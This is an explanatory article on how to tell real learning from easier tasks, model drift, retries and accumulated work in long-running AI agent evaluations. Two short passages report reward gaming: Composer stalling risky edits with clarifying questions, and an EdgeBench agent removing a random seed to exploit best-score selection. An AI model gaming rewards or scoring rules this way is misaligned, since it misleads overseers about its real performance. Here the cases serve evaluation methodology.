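# Separating learning from time and ordering effects in long-running AI evaluations

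## Why a rising score need not mean learning

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or a database connection, over many steps. Most benchmarks give an agent separate problems and restart it for each one. Because companies now use agents for long stretches in one code repository or database, some newer evaluations have the agent work through a long series of related problems and let it keep what it picks up along the way. These evaluations score each problem in order, but higher scores on later problems do not by themselves show that the agent learned.

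*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) includes a task in which an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for one product group and in dollars for the others. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores the fraction of the 15 queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. If the agent answers every question correctly, using nine queries per question on the first ten questions and three on the last ten, its average score rises from 0.4 on the first ten to 0.8 on the last ten.

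The agent may have learned early which prices are in cents and no longer need to check. But the last ten questions may also require fewer look-ups. The designers also rename a table and split a column after question 20, so the agent is querying a different database at the end than at the start.

Each of the 40 questions is a task, meaning one problem with its own score. (Asawa and colleagues call this an instance and use "task" for the whole series.) A run is one pass of an agent through such a series, or one long attempt at a single task. The schedule is the full order in which a run presents its tasks, and a task's position is its place in that order. Position differs from elapsed time, which is the clock time since the run began. An agent may spend an hour on the first three questions and another hour on the next thirty. If the provider replaces the model at noon, the new model answers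 every question the agent reaches after noon, whatever its position.

A stateful agent's experience is whatever it keeps from earlier tasks and carries into the next one. A stateless agent starts every task fresh, so its work on one question cannot help it on the next. Carryover is any influence of an earlier task on a later one. It can be harmful, as when the agent writes down a wrong column name and keeps using it. Drift is any change over time in the served model, the test environment or the agent's behaviour, other than learning the tested skill.

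The learning effect, then, is the difference that experience makes to performance on the same task under the same conditions. Measuring it means comparing two agents on question 34, one with its notes from the first 33 questions and one without them, rather than comparing scores on questions 4 and 34.

### How an agent keeps experience when its weights stay fixed

It may seem odd that such an agent can learn at all. A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and in many agents they do not change during use. Each call to the model starts from the same weights and depends on the context, which is the input the model processes in that call. Anything the agent keeps must therefore sit outside the model and come back in as input. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes this as a loop of writing, managing and reading:

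$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, uses $R$ to read the relevant part of its memory $M_t$, and chooses an action $a_t$ given its current goals $g_t$. The function $U$ then updates the memory using the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward $r_t$. If the weights $\theta$ are fixed, they are the same at question 40 as at question 1, so everything the agent has kept is in $M$.

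The simplest memory is the transcript. The software around the model leaves all the earlier questions, queries and results in the context, and the model processes them again on every call. Once the history outgrows the context window, the software has to drop or summarise old material, and Du warns that repeated summaries tend to lose rare details, which may be the important ones. Other agents keep a notepad, which the model revises as it works and the software inserts at the start of the next step. Retrieved memory can hold far more. A program stores many short records and searches for the few that best match the current question.

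An agent that keeps its workspace from task to task can also carry over files, such as scripts, tables and small statistical models. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that write control programs for robots. Each task begins in a fresh workspace, but the agent inherits a library of code and written notes from the best programs of earlier tasks.

Some systems also change the model's weights. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the agent's own attempts as it moves from task to task. Experience stored in the weights takes up no room in the context, but updating them takes a lot of compute, and an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on others. Cursor, a coding-tool company, updates the weights of its deployed coding model, Composer. *Improving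 Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions into a training signal and ships a new version as often as every five hours.

Surveys of the field classify memory in roughly the same way, by where it is stored. *Learning to Remember* (2026) separates memory outside the model's parameters from memory in its activations, adapters or weights, and *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides it into token-level, parametric and latent memory. The distinction matters in practice because any evaluator can read a notepad, delete it and run the agent again, but needs a saved copy of the old weights to undo a weight update.

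### What else can move the score

The simplest alternative explanation is that the later tasks are easier. If the first ten database questions ask for comparisons across product groups and the last ten ask for simple counts, the score will rise even for an agent with no memory. Selecting which tasks count can also raise the score. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 task ladders of five levels each, and one of its pass rates includes, at each level, only the ladders on which the agent has passed every earlier level. By the last level, this pass rate excludes many of the hard ladders.

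The model may also change during a run. An evaluator who uses a model over the internet requests it by name, and the provider decides which weights that name refers to. At Cursor's fastest pace of updates, a day-long run could use several versions of Composer. Cursor could fairly say that Composer had learned from its users, but for someone evaluating a single run, the same updates are drift. Providers also withdraw models. DeepSeek-v4-flash's provider retired it while Wang and colleagues were partway through their hardest set of simulated tasks.

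Test environments also change, especially live websites. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had to drop some tasks from a benchmark of business software because website updates had made them invalid. An update that made tasks easier, for example by shortening a menu, would raise every agent's scores from that day on.

More attempts can also raise a score without any learning. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.2$, that is 20% with one attempt and 67% with five. So if some check can pick out the successful attempt, an agent's score can rise steeply with no change in $p$ when it has more time for retries on later tasks or someone raises its budget.

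During a long run on one piece of work, the score may rise because the work has improved, even if the agent has not become more skilled. An agent that edits the same program for ten hours and keeps every edit that helps will end with a better program, but its next edit may be no better than its first. This problem arises in Wang and colleagues' study, where the agent revises robot programs over a session while its weights stay fixed. Finding out whether it has become better at writing such programs requires testing it on a new task.

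A score can also rise by chance, especially when the comparison rests on only ten questions at each end of the run. Suppose evaluators mark each answer right or wrong, and the agent has a 60% chance of getting each question right throughout. In about one run in four, it will get at least two more right among the last ten than among the first ten. Memory can make this worse. Ye and colleagues point out that what an agent stores depends on how its early tasks turned out, so early luck can compound, and two runs of the same agent can end up with quite different memories.

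Wang and colleagues also list five ways in which a self-improving agent can look better than it is: more attempts, a larger budget, luck, familiar tasks (the agent does well only on what it has practised), and privileged information, such as simulator data that a real robot would never have. Privileged information is hard to classify. If an agent happens to find the answer key at question 15 and notes where it is, it will do better on question 34 than it would have done without the note. This is a learning effect by the definition above, although the evaluation was meant to test a different skill.

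The same effects can also hide real learning behind a flat or falling curve. Ye and colleagues observe that the default order in popular web-browsing benchmarks tends to start with easier tasks, possibly because the annotators wrote the simple ones first. If experience raises the score by ten percentage points over a run and harder tasks lower it by ten, the curve is flat. In the database case, an agent that learned the old layout thoroughly may do badly right after question 20, when part of what it knows goes out of date. Harmful carryover can cancel helpful carryover, and as Du notes, one bad entry can contaminate a memory for many steps. An agent that starts close to the maximum score also has little room to improve it.

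Making tasks equally difficult removes only one of the causes above. Asawa and colleagues write that a rising curve is then a reliable signal of learning. This is reasonable for a benchmark that also holds the model, the environment and the number of tries constant and repeats its runs, but it is too strong a claim for evaluations in general.

The causes also interact, so their effects do not simply add up. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), for example, presents a system that revises its saved skills based on results. The system estimates success rates from counts of successes and failures, and a given set of outcomes produces the same counts in any order. But early outcomes can trigger changes to the skills, which then affect later outcomes. If the tasks are shuffled, the agent may reach the same question with different skills, so the outcomes can differ.

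### Scoring each task before the agent learns from it

If an agent practises a task, sees the solution and then takes the same task as a test, a high score may reflect only recall. Test-then-train scoring is an old and simple way to prevent this kind of false improvement. The agent attempts each task, the evaluator records the score, and only then may the agent store anything from the task or update its weights.

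Statisticians call this prequential evaluation, which goes back to Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). Dawid's later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, explains that the word joins "predictive" and "sequential". The original subject was forecasting. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, summarise the idea as converting a method of inference into a forecasting system and judging it by the success of its one-step-ahead forecasts. For example, a weather forecaster announces a chance of rain for tomorrow before finding out whether it rains, and uses the outcome only for later forecasts.

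Cross-validation, which tests on data that the analyst has temporarily set aside, also meets that requirement. However, it can use observation A to help predict B in one round and B to help predict A in another. Prequential evaluation predicts each observation only from earlier ones, which is why Dawid regards it as the stricter safeguard against misleadingly good results.

Mirtaheri and colleagues apply the scheme to agents. For each task the agent makes 16 parallel attempts from the same context and weights, and the share that succeed is its score on that task. Using 16 attempts gives an estimate of the success rate where a single attempt would give only a pass or a fail. The agent may then adapt and practise the same task in further rounds, but those rounds do not count. The score for the whole run is the average over its $N$ tasks:

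$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the success rate in the first round on task $j$. An average of this kind lags behind the agent's present level, because it still includes the early tasks. If an agent scores 0.4 on each of the first twenty database questions and 0.8 on each of the next twenty, the average over the run is 0.6. An average over only the latest ten questions gives 0.8. For a progress curve the second is usually the better choice, though with so few tasks it is also the noisier one.

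Test-then-train scoring only keeps a task's own solution from affecting its score. The score can still rise for other reasons. For example, task 30 might be a near copy of task 12, later tasks might be easier, or the provider might replace the model during the evaluation.

### What depends on the answer

A customer who buys a memory system because its scores rise during an evaluation may be misled if the later tasks were easier. Someone who trusts that an agent will improve with use may also accept poor early performance that never improves. Ye and colleagues note that businesses often have little tolerance for mistakes, and that an early mistake can spread unnoticed for a long time and do damage that may be impossible to reverse.

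This also matters for safety testing. A test of a fresh agent shows only how it behaves at first. If its behaviour shifts with use, the result may no longer hold after the agent has accumulated two months of notes, and whoever is responsible for the agent needs to know whether experience caused the shift.

Composer, for example, at one stage learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the training process did not penalise it for code it never wrote. Jackson and colleagues, who could see the whole training process, noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. A customer who saw only that the tool was making fewer edits might have blamed harder requests, an editor setting, or something the agent had stored about the project. Clearing the agent's notes would not have helped, because the behaviour came from training.

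## What a single run cannot tell apart

A little algebra shows why nobody can settle these questions from one run, however closely they study the curve. Suppose the score on the task at position $k$ is a sum of separate contributions:

$$Y_k = \mu + e_k + d(t_k) + \ell(x_k) + \varepsilon_k$$

$\mu$ is a fresh agent's average score on the first task, and $e_k$ is how much easier the task at position $k$ is than the first one. $d(t_k)$ is the effect of elapsed time $t_k$, including any drift, and $\ell(x_k)$ is the effect of experience $x_k$, counted as the number of tasks the agent has finished. $\varepsilon_k$ is noise that averages zero. The model is additive, meaning that the amount each cause adds doesn't depend on the others. This assumption often fails. It makes the problem easier, but one run still cannot separate these effects.

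Take a run of 31 tasks, one per hour, in which the chance of success climbs steadily from 30% to 60%. When the agent reaches position $k$, it has finished $k-1$ tasks and $k-1$ hours have passed. If each cause works in a straight line, with a slope of $a$ points per task for ease, $b$ for time and $c$ for experience, the expected score in percent is

$$30 + (a+b+c)(k-1)$$

The observed curve requires $a+b+c=1$ and nothing more. Three simple choices satisfy it, and they differ only in what a fresh agent would have scored on the last task:

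| Explanation | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Predicted score, task 1 | Predicted score, task 31 | Fresh agent on task 31 at hour 30 | Fresh agent on task 31 at hour 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| All easier tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All change in the served model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30% | 60% | 60% | 30% |

A provider would produce exactly the slope in the last row if it gradually moved its traffic from a model with a 30% success rate to one with a 60% rate, although providers usually replace a model all at once. Infinitely many mixtures also fit, including some in which learning hurts the agent's performance. With $a=2$, $b=0$ and $c=-1$, easier tasks raise the success rate by 60 points over the run and the agent's accumulated notes lower it by 30, which gives the same curve.

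The shape of the curve doesn't separate the effects either. A sudden jump at task 16 could come from a model update, from the agent working out the database at task 15, or from easy questions starting at 16. In the general formula, adding any function of position to the ease of the tasks and subtracting it from the effect of experience leaves every prediction unchanged. More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Running a thousand copies of the agent side by side through the same schedule would average out the noise and give a very precise value for $a+b+c$, but not for $a$, $b$ or $c$ separately.

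Agents work at an uneven pace, so elapsed time and experience are slightly less correlated than they would be at a steady pace. Relying on this variation to separate the two is risky because agents usually slow down on hard tasks, so slow stretches also differ from fast ones in difficulty. Each task also appears at only one position in the run, whatever the pace.

Running several agents through one schedule can show how much more one learns than another. In *Continual Learning Exam*, all systems work through the same sequence of tasks with their weights frozen. Suppose one agent's curve rises by 20 points more than another's over the same days. If the additive model holds, task ease and time cancel out, so the 20 points are the difference between the two agents' learning effects. If the second agent cannot learn at all, the 20 points are the first agent's learning effect.

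### The same task at the same moment

This comparison fits a standard definition in statistics. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on a unit $u$ as $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$, the outcome that $u$ would have with the treatment minus the outcome that the same $u$ would have without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because at most one of them ever happens. For an agent, the unit is one task $i$ at one moment $\tau$, and the treatment is the experience $h$ that the agent brings to it. In this notation the learning effect is

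$$L_i(\tau,h) = E[Y_{i,\tau}(h)] - E[Y_{i,\tau}(\varnothing)]$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no experience and $E$ marks an average over repeated attempts.

This definition shows exactly what is wrong with reading learning off a curve. The rise from the first task to the last is always the sum of two differences:

$$Y_{31}(h) - Y_1(\varnothing) = [Y_{31}(h) - Y_{31}(\varnothing)] + [Y_{31}(\varnothing) - Y_1(\varnothing)]$$

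The first bracket is the learning effect on task 31. The second is how much better a fresh agent would do on task 31 at the end than on task 1 at the start, so it includes the effects of both the easier tasks and the drift. This split is arithmetic and doesn't require an additive model. A single run gives only the left-hand side. The second bracket can be large. Ye and colleagues found that, in the default order of two web-browsing benchmark sets, the success rate of an agent with no memory fell from around 75% on the early tasks to below 40% after task 150.

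Asawa and colleagues define an agent's gain as its stateful score minus its stateless score on the same task. They argue that whatever makes the task easy or hard affects both scores and cancels. That is right for difficulty, but changes that happen between the two runs don't cancel. If the evaluator does the stateless run a week after the stateful one and the provider has updated the model in between, the update affects only the stateless score.

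Holland also insists that an effect is always relative to some alternative, and "without experience" could mean several things. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two alternatives to study agents that build up memories or skills over a series of trading episodes. It compares each agent with a baseline that goes through the same episodes but stores nothing, and with the same agent when it cannot access its stored material during the test. A method called Reflection beat the baseline by 0.17 on held-out episodes similar to the ones it had learned from and by 0.16 on less similar ones, but removing its stored material lowered its held-out score by only 0.015. If the stored material were the only difference between Reflection and the baseline, these figures should be roughly equal. The gap may come from other parts of the method, or it may be noise.

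### Which manipulation breaks which tie

Evaluators can separate the causes by changing how they run the agent. Each of the four main manipulations separates some causes but leaves others confounded.

| Manipulation | What the evaluator does | Tie it breaks | What still moves together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Gives copies of the agent the same tasks in different random orders | Task ease and position | Experience and elapsed time |
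| Resetting state | Runs a second copy through the same schedule at the same time and clears its state before every task | Experience and the other two causes | Task ease and elapsed time |
| Staggering start times | Starts identical copies on the same schedule on different dates | Calendar date and position | Task ease, experience and time since the start of the run |
| Testing snapshots | Saves the agent after, say, 0, 10, 20 and 30 tasks and tests every copy on the same held-out tasks in one session | Experience and the other two causes | The number of tasks the agent has done and which tasks they were |

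In the example, shuffling makes tasks equally easy on average at every position, which removes $a$ and leaves a slope of $b+c$. If the average curve over many orders still rises from 30% to 60%, easier tasks did not cause the rise, but an improvement in the served model could have. A reset copy has a slope of $a+b$, and subtracting that from the original slope gives $c$.

In a single run, you can't distinguish effects tied to a calendar date, such as a provider's update, from effects tied to the time since the run started, such as a log file slowly filling a disk. Staggering the start dates of several copies separates the two. If one copy starts on Monday and another on Thursday, an update on Friday reaches them at different points in their runs, which makes it easy to recognise. The disk fills up at the same point in both runs, so its effect still looks like something the agent has learned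 or forgotten.

Snapshots measure how much the agent's experience helps on the held-out tasks, which may be more or less than it helps on the next task in the run, as measured by comparison with a reset copy. If the later tasks closely resemble the earlier ones but the held-out tasks do not, snapshots may show little learning even when the reset comparison shows a lot.

Tasks in some benchmarks can't be shuffled. In *Continual Learning Exam*, for example, the levels of a ladder build on one another. But an evaluator can start at any level, and the benchmark supplies the support files needed there, so a fresh agent that starts at level four can be compared with one that has worked its way up. The two agents' files have to match. If the experienced agent relies on its own flawed spreadsheet from level two and the fresh agent gets a correct one, the comparison mixes the effect of learning with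 the effect of the spreadsheet's quality.

### Retesting people

Psychologists face the same problem when they give the same people a memory test every year. Each time, a person is a year older and has taken the test one more time. Practice tends to raise the score and ageing tends to lower it, so a person's memory can decline while their score holds steady. Hoffman, Hofer and Sliwinski (*On the confounds among retest gains and age-cohort differences*, 2011) point out that when the tests come at equal intervals, time and the number of earlier tests correlate perfectly.

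Researchers usually try to separate practice from ageing by recruiting people of different ages and assuming age convergence, which means that differences between people of different ages match the changes that one person goes through. If this assumption holds, comparing 70-year-olds with 75-year-olds at their first test shows the effect of five years of ageing without practice, and the researcher can attribute the rest of a person's change over five years to practice. But the 75-year-olds were also born earlier and may have had less schooling. Hoffman and colleagues simulated studies in which the assumption failed, and found substantial bias and too many false positives in the estimated practice effects. They concluded that typical long-term studies may be unable to distinguish practice from ageing.

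McCormick (2021), in *Multi-Level Multi-Growth Models*, simulated 1,000 studies in which practice improved scores and age had no effect. In each study, 150 people started at the same age and took five tests about a year apart. When the analysis included only age, the whole practice effect appeared as an effect of age, and it was statistically significant in every study. Including both age and practice removed the bias on average, but the two had a correlation of 0.998 and the estimates were unstable. The true practice effect was 0.3, but the estimates ranged from −0.78 to 1.60, and only 12.6% of the studies detected the effect.

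McCormick then kept the total at 750 test results but had 250 people start at different ages and take three tests each. The correlation fell to 0.379, the estimates of the practice effect ran from 0.15 to 0.47, and the effect was detected in every study. Since the amount of data was the same, the improvement came from the design. Staggering was not enough by itself, though, because the effect of age still appeared significant in 86.5% of the staggered studies when the analysis left out practice. Someone who staggers the start dates of an agent's runs but plots scores only against calendar date could make the same mistake.

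Two other designs from this field have close equivalents in AI evaluation.

*Parameterizing Practice in a Longitudinal Measurement Burst Design* (Tamburri, McDowell and MacDonald, 2022) describes a design that uses a waiting list. Thorvaldsson and colleagues tested a random third of their participants between the ages of 70 and 81 and did not test the others during those years. From age 85 they tested people from both groups and used the difference between the groups to estimate the average effect of the earlier testing. In an AI evaluation, a reset copy of the agent takes the place of the waiting-list group. The design gives only a group average because nobody can be in both groups.

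Tamburri and colleagues tested 304 older adults in measurement bursts, which are sets of several tests within weeks, repeated each year. They assume that hardly anyone ages noticeably within a burst, so they attribute change within a burst to practice and change between years mostly to ageing. On a harder task, response times became more consistent within bursts and showed no change across years. On a simpler task, they were stable within bursts and became less consistent over the years. An evaluator could similarly give an agent 20 tasks in an hour, pause it for a day and then give it 20 more.

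### Age, period and cohort

Sociologists face a related problem when they ask whether an attitude changes because people get older (age), because of events at the time (period) or because of when people were born (cohort). Age equals period minus cohort, and *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) gives a short proof that the data therefore cannot determine the three slopes separately. If each variable is measured from its midpoint, age minus period plus cohort is zero for everyone. Adding $s$ times that sum to the model, for any number $s$, changes no prediction, but it raises the age and cohort slopes by $s$ and lowers the period slope by $s$.

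*Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) explains that only the straight-line parts of the age, period and cohort effects are impossible to separate. With data on many cohorts, researchers can still recover the bends in each effect. A single agent run provides less information because it resembles following one cohort, which Fosse and Winship note yields only the sum of the age and period effects.

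Researchers get an answer by adding assumptions. Many drop one of the three variables, which sets its effect to zero. Others assume that two neighbouring groups have equal effects, as one tuberculosis study did for children aged 5–9 and 10–14. Fosse and Winship are sceptical of both approaches unless the assumption has been tested or has a theory behind it. They prefer to set limits on the size or direction of the effects. In the agent example, suppose separate evidence shows that easier tasks added between 0 and 10 points and that drift changed the score by between −5 and 5. The score rose by 30 points, so learning added between 15 and 35. The upper limit exceeds 30 because drift may have lowered the score.

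AI evaluators can often create the conditions that these researchers have to assume. Holland explains that an experimenter can learn both potential outcomes if two units are alike in every way that matters, or if one unit returns to its original condition after the first trial and responds the same way later. Researchers can't copy a 75-year-old or undo the effect of a practice test, but an evaluator can copy an agent's files exactly, give only one copy the experience, and test both at the same time. Starting every run from the same files also removes most of the cohort effect.

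The copy has to be complete. If the agent added a helpful index to the database, clearing only its notes leaves some of its experience in place. With a hosted model, the evaluator controls the notes but not the weights. A run that began before a model update may still contain notes written by the old model, which is a cohort effect.

### When the parts do not add up

Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks without notes and 40% with them, and its replacement solves 40% without notes and 60% with them. An agent that starts with the old model and no notes and ends with the new model and good notes improves from 30% to 60%. Adding the notes before the new model attributes 10 points of that gain to learning and 20 to the model, and adding the model first reverses the split. Ten of the points appear only when the new model and the notes are combined, and no experiment can show which of the two causes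 they belong to. The learning effect is still well defined at each moment, at 10 points with the old model and 20 with the new one.

Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, uses bricklaying to explain when the contributions of genes and environment can be separately measured. If two people each lay bricks, counting the bricks gives a fair measure of their contributions. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin allows one exception, the additive case, in which each cause makes the same difference whatever the level of the other. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) goes further, arguing that the main mistake in its own field is to assume that independent,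 additive effects exist at all.

To check whether an effect is constant, Holland suggests estimating it separately in different subgroups, where it should come out the same. For agents, the subgroups could be easy and hard tasks, or tasks before and after a model update. Some variation is bound to appear near the top of the scale. Going from 30% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 3.5, but the same multiplication takes an easier task from 80% to 93%, a rise of only 13 points. Evaluators therefore have to say whether they are claiming a constant effect on the odds or in percentage points.

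A deeper problem is that what an agent learns can depend on the order of the tasks. Imagine that task A shows clearly that prices are in cents, while task B leaves the agent to guess. If A comes first, the agent records the right unit, uses it on B and then solves task C 60% of the time. If B comes first, it guesses dollars, writes that down and trusts the note even after seeing A, and it solves C only 20% of the time. A fresh agent solves C 30% of the time. The agent reaches C at the same position after the same two tasks in both orders, yet its experience raises its success rate by 30 points in the first and lowers it by 10 in the second. The additive model has only one number, $\ell(2)$, for both effects. This scenario is plausible because Asawa and colleagues often saw agents cling to early mistaken beliefs despite feedback.

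There are then two quantities to report. One is $L_s(i)$, the learning effect on task $i$ under a particular schedule $s$. The other is its average over a set $S$ of schedules:

$$\bar{L}(i) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} L_s(i)$$

For task C, the average is 10 points, which doesn't match the result in either order. The average also depends on which schedules are in $S$, just as Lewontin's genetic and environmental shares depend on the population sampled. Ye and colleagues found a gain of 1.5 points in the default order and a loss of 4.5 points in shuffled orders, so the choice of schedules can determine whether a memory system appears to help.

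A company that puts every new agent through the same introductory tasks in the same order needs to know the learning effect under that order. A help desk cannot choose the order of its requests, so it needs to know the average effect over the orders it is likely to see, and roughly how bad the effect is under the worst orders.

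## Long runs on one task: learning, accumulated work and repeated tries

In some of the longest evaluations, the agent works on one large problem for many hours and submits improved versions as it goes. With only one task, the score can't rise because later tasks are easier. But it can rise even if the agent learns nothing, because the agent keeps building on the same work and has many chances to submit a good version.

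*EdgeBench* (2026), which ByteDance's Seed research team published in July, is a large study of this kind. It has 134 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language or building a large machine-checked proof. According to the team's records, each task takes a human expert 57 hours on average. The agent works in one container and submits its files to a second one, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or limited feedback. The researchers ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three times on each task for 12 hours, and plotted the best score so far against elapsed time.

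### Why the best score so far keeps rising

The curves for single tasks are jagged, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all 134 tasks they become very smooth, and they closely follow a formula called a log-sigmoid:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S_{\max}$ is the curve's ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. The fit has an $R^2$ of at least 0.997 for every model, where 1 is perfect. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the remaining hours with a typical error below one point. The researchers call this a scaling law of learning. They derive it from a theory in which solving part of a task helps the agent solve the rest, so progress is fastest when about half the task is done.

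However, a best score so far can never fall, and it rises even for an agent that learns nothing. Suppose an agent makes independent tries, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 60. The chance that all $n$ tries score below $x$ is $(x/60)^n$, so the expected best score is

$$\int_0^{60}\left[1-\left(\frac{x}{60}\right)^n\right]dx = \frac{60n}{n+1}$$

For one to six tries, this gives 30, 40, 45, 48, 50 and 51.4. The curve rises by more than 21 points and is levelling off, even though the sixth try is no better than the first on average.

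This is also the log-sigmoid. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $n$ gives $60/(1+1/n)$, which is the formula above with a ceiling of 60, $\beta = 1$ and $t_{\text{mid}}$ equal to the length of one try. Unevenly spread scores can also give a log-sigmoid. If most tries are poor, for example because each score is 60 times the cube of a random number between 0 and 1, the expected best is $60n/(n+3)$, which reaches its halfway point after three tries instead of one.

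The no-learning version comes very close to real data. With a ceiling of 55 and a midpoint of 0.82 hours, it matches the average scores that *EdgeBench* reports for Claude Opus 4.8 to within 0.3 points:

| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, average best score so far | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Independent tries, $55/(1+0.82/t)$ | 39.0 | 45.6 | 48.4 | 49.9 | 50.8 | 51.5 |

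An agent that started from scratch every 49 minutes and scored at random between 0 and 55 each time would have nearly the same curve once the steps between tries were smoothed out. Opus 4.8 may well have been learning, but nobody could tell from this curve.

The researchers compare the log-sigmoid with other S-shaped curves. Its typical error was 0.390 points, against 0.398 and 0.402 for two rivals and 0.404 for a third, the Weibull curve. They accept that these differences are too small to show which curve is right. They treat the Weibull curve as the natural shape for repeated sampling, which is correct for tasks that an agent either passes or fails. But most of these tasks have graded scores, and repeated sampling can then produce the log-sigmoid exactly.

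During development, the team also saw an agent exploit the best-score rule on a task that involved writing a program to play the dungeon game NetHack. The agent removed a fixed random seed from its program because it had worked out that more variable results gave it a better chance of one lucky evaluation. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484. The team revised or dropped the tasks where it found such tricks, and now scores tasks with random outcomes over several hidden seeds.

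### Restarting from scratch

*EdgeBench* controls for this problem. On 17 tasks, it compared two ways for Opus 4.8 to use the same 12 hours. In one, the model worked continuously and kept its files, its context and all the feedback it had received. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from a clean start, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs ended at 43.0 points and the restarts at 36.1.

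The figure for continuous runs is an average of three runs per task. For the restarts, the researchers estimated the best of $k$ attempts by averaging over every group of $k$ among the six. At four hours there are 15 groups for each task, but at 12 hours there is only one, so the 36.1 comes from a single set of six attempts per task and is the noisiest point on its curve.

A gap of 6.9 points is good evidence that the 12-hour score is more than the best of six two-hour tries. The researchers conclude that agents do learn from experience beyond repeated sampling, but the control doesn't fully support this, because a restart takes away much more than what the agent has learned. If it takes half an hour to read the documentation and get a first version running, the continuous agent does that once, while the restarted agent spends three hours on it across its six tries. A restarted agent also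 can't finish anything that needs more than two hours of steady work. If a compiler takes five hours to write, the continuous agent can finish it and win even if it learns nothing along the way. Each restart also deletes the artefact (the program, proof or data file the agent is producing) along with anything the agent has found out.

The gap probably also depends on the length of the attempts. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares agents that keep their state across a series of research tasks with agents that lose it. It finds that the advantage of keeping state, measured by final score, shrinks as the time per task grows from 15 minutes to an hour. Three four-hour attempts might therefore have come closer to the continuous run than six two-hour ones did.

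Two other benchmarks show gaps of about the same size. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, used recorded runs from AutoLab, which has 36 research-engineering tasks, and FrontierSWE, which has 34 software tasks. Both benchmarks keep the scores of intermediate submissions, so the researchers could work out what would have happened if a fresh run of the same model had taken over partway through. Switching to a fresh run after 10% of the time lowered the score by 5.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 5.1 on FrontierSWE. Even when a run on AutoLab had gone 30% of its time without improvement, continuing it scored 6.2 points higher than starting again. These comparisons have the same weakness as the one in *EdgeBench*, because a fresh run also loses the unfinished work.

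In the same data, agents often quit before their time was up. When Zheng and colleagues filled the leftover time with fresh runs, the best score rose by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. This gain depends entirely on keeping the best result. If the evaluator kept the last result instead, restarting scored 7.7 and 8.6 points below a single run.

Researchers can also match budgets by candidate solutions or tokens instead of hours. In evolutionary search, a program repeatedly asks a model to modify or combine its earlier solutions. Researchers usually compare this with independent sampling by giving both methods the same number of candidate solutions. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found in 600 logged runs that this gave evolution about six times the budget of independent sampling. When they matched the number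 of tokens and removed solutions that exploited the scorer, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It won the other three, all on one task, by 23% to 28%. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) similarly reports that in four domains, at least one of two simple methods always matched or beat the specialised system on the same budget. But one of those simple methods builds on its earlier attempts, so the result is stronger evidence against the benefit of complicated search than against the benefit of experience.

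Independent sampling also performs very poorly on some tasks. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that designs a learning agent's observations and rewards. On a medium-difficulty grid world, 30 independent designs had an average success rate of 2.1%, while a design produced by repeated testing and revision reached 97%. On a robot-arm task, the figures were 10.9% and 67%. Even the best of the 30 independent designs fell far short of the revised design on every task. A good design here needs many choices to be right together, and a single try rarely gets them all. It seems that extra tries alone explain the gains on some benchmarks but not on others, so each benchmark needs its own control.

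### A better artefact or a better agent

If a continuous run beats restarts by a wide margin, the agent may have become better at the task, or it may just have been building on work it had already done.

One *EdgeBench* run shows how hard it is to separate learning from accumulated work. GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the signal analysis from the first detection of gravitational waves. Over 12 hours and 224 submissions, its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, with only 27 submissions raising it by at least 0.1 points. It first built a pipeline that produced all the required files. Between the fourth and fifth hours it calibrated its model of the two black holes, which produced the largest gain. It then left that model alone and spent most of the remaining time on the waveform from one detector, raising the waveform's score from about 47 to 95. Each step depended on the earlier ones. But a different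 agent given the same half-finished pipeline at hour five, without knowing how it was built, might have fixed the waveform just as quickly.

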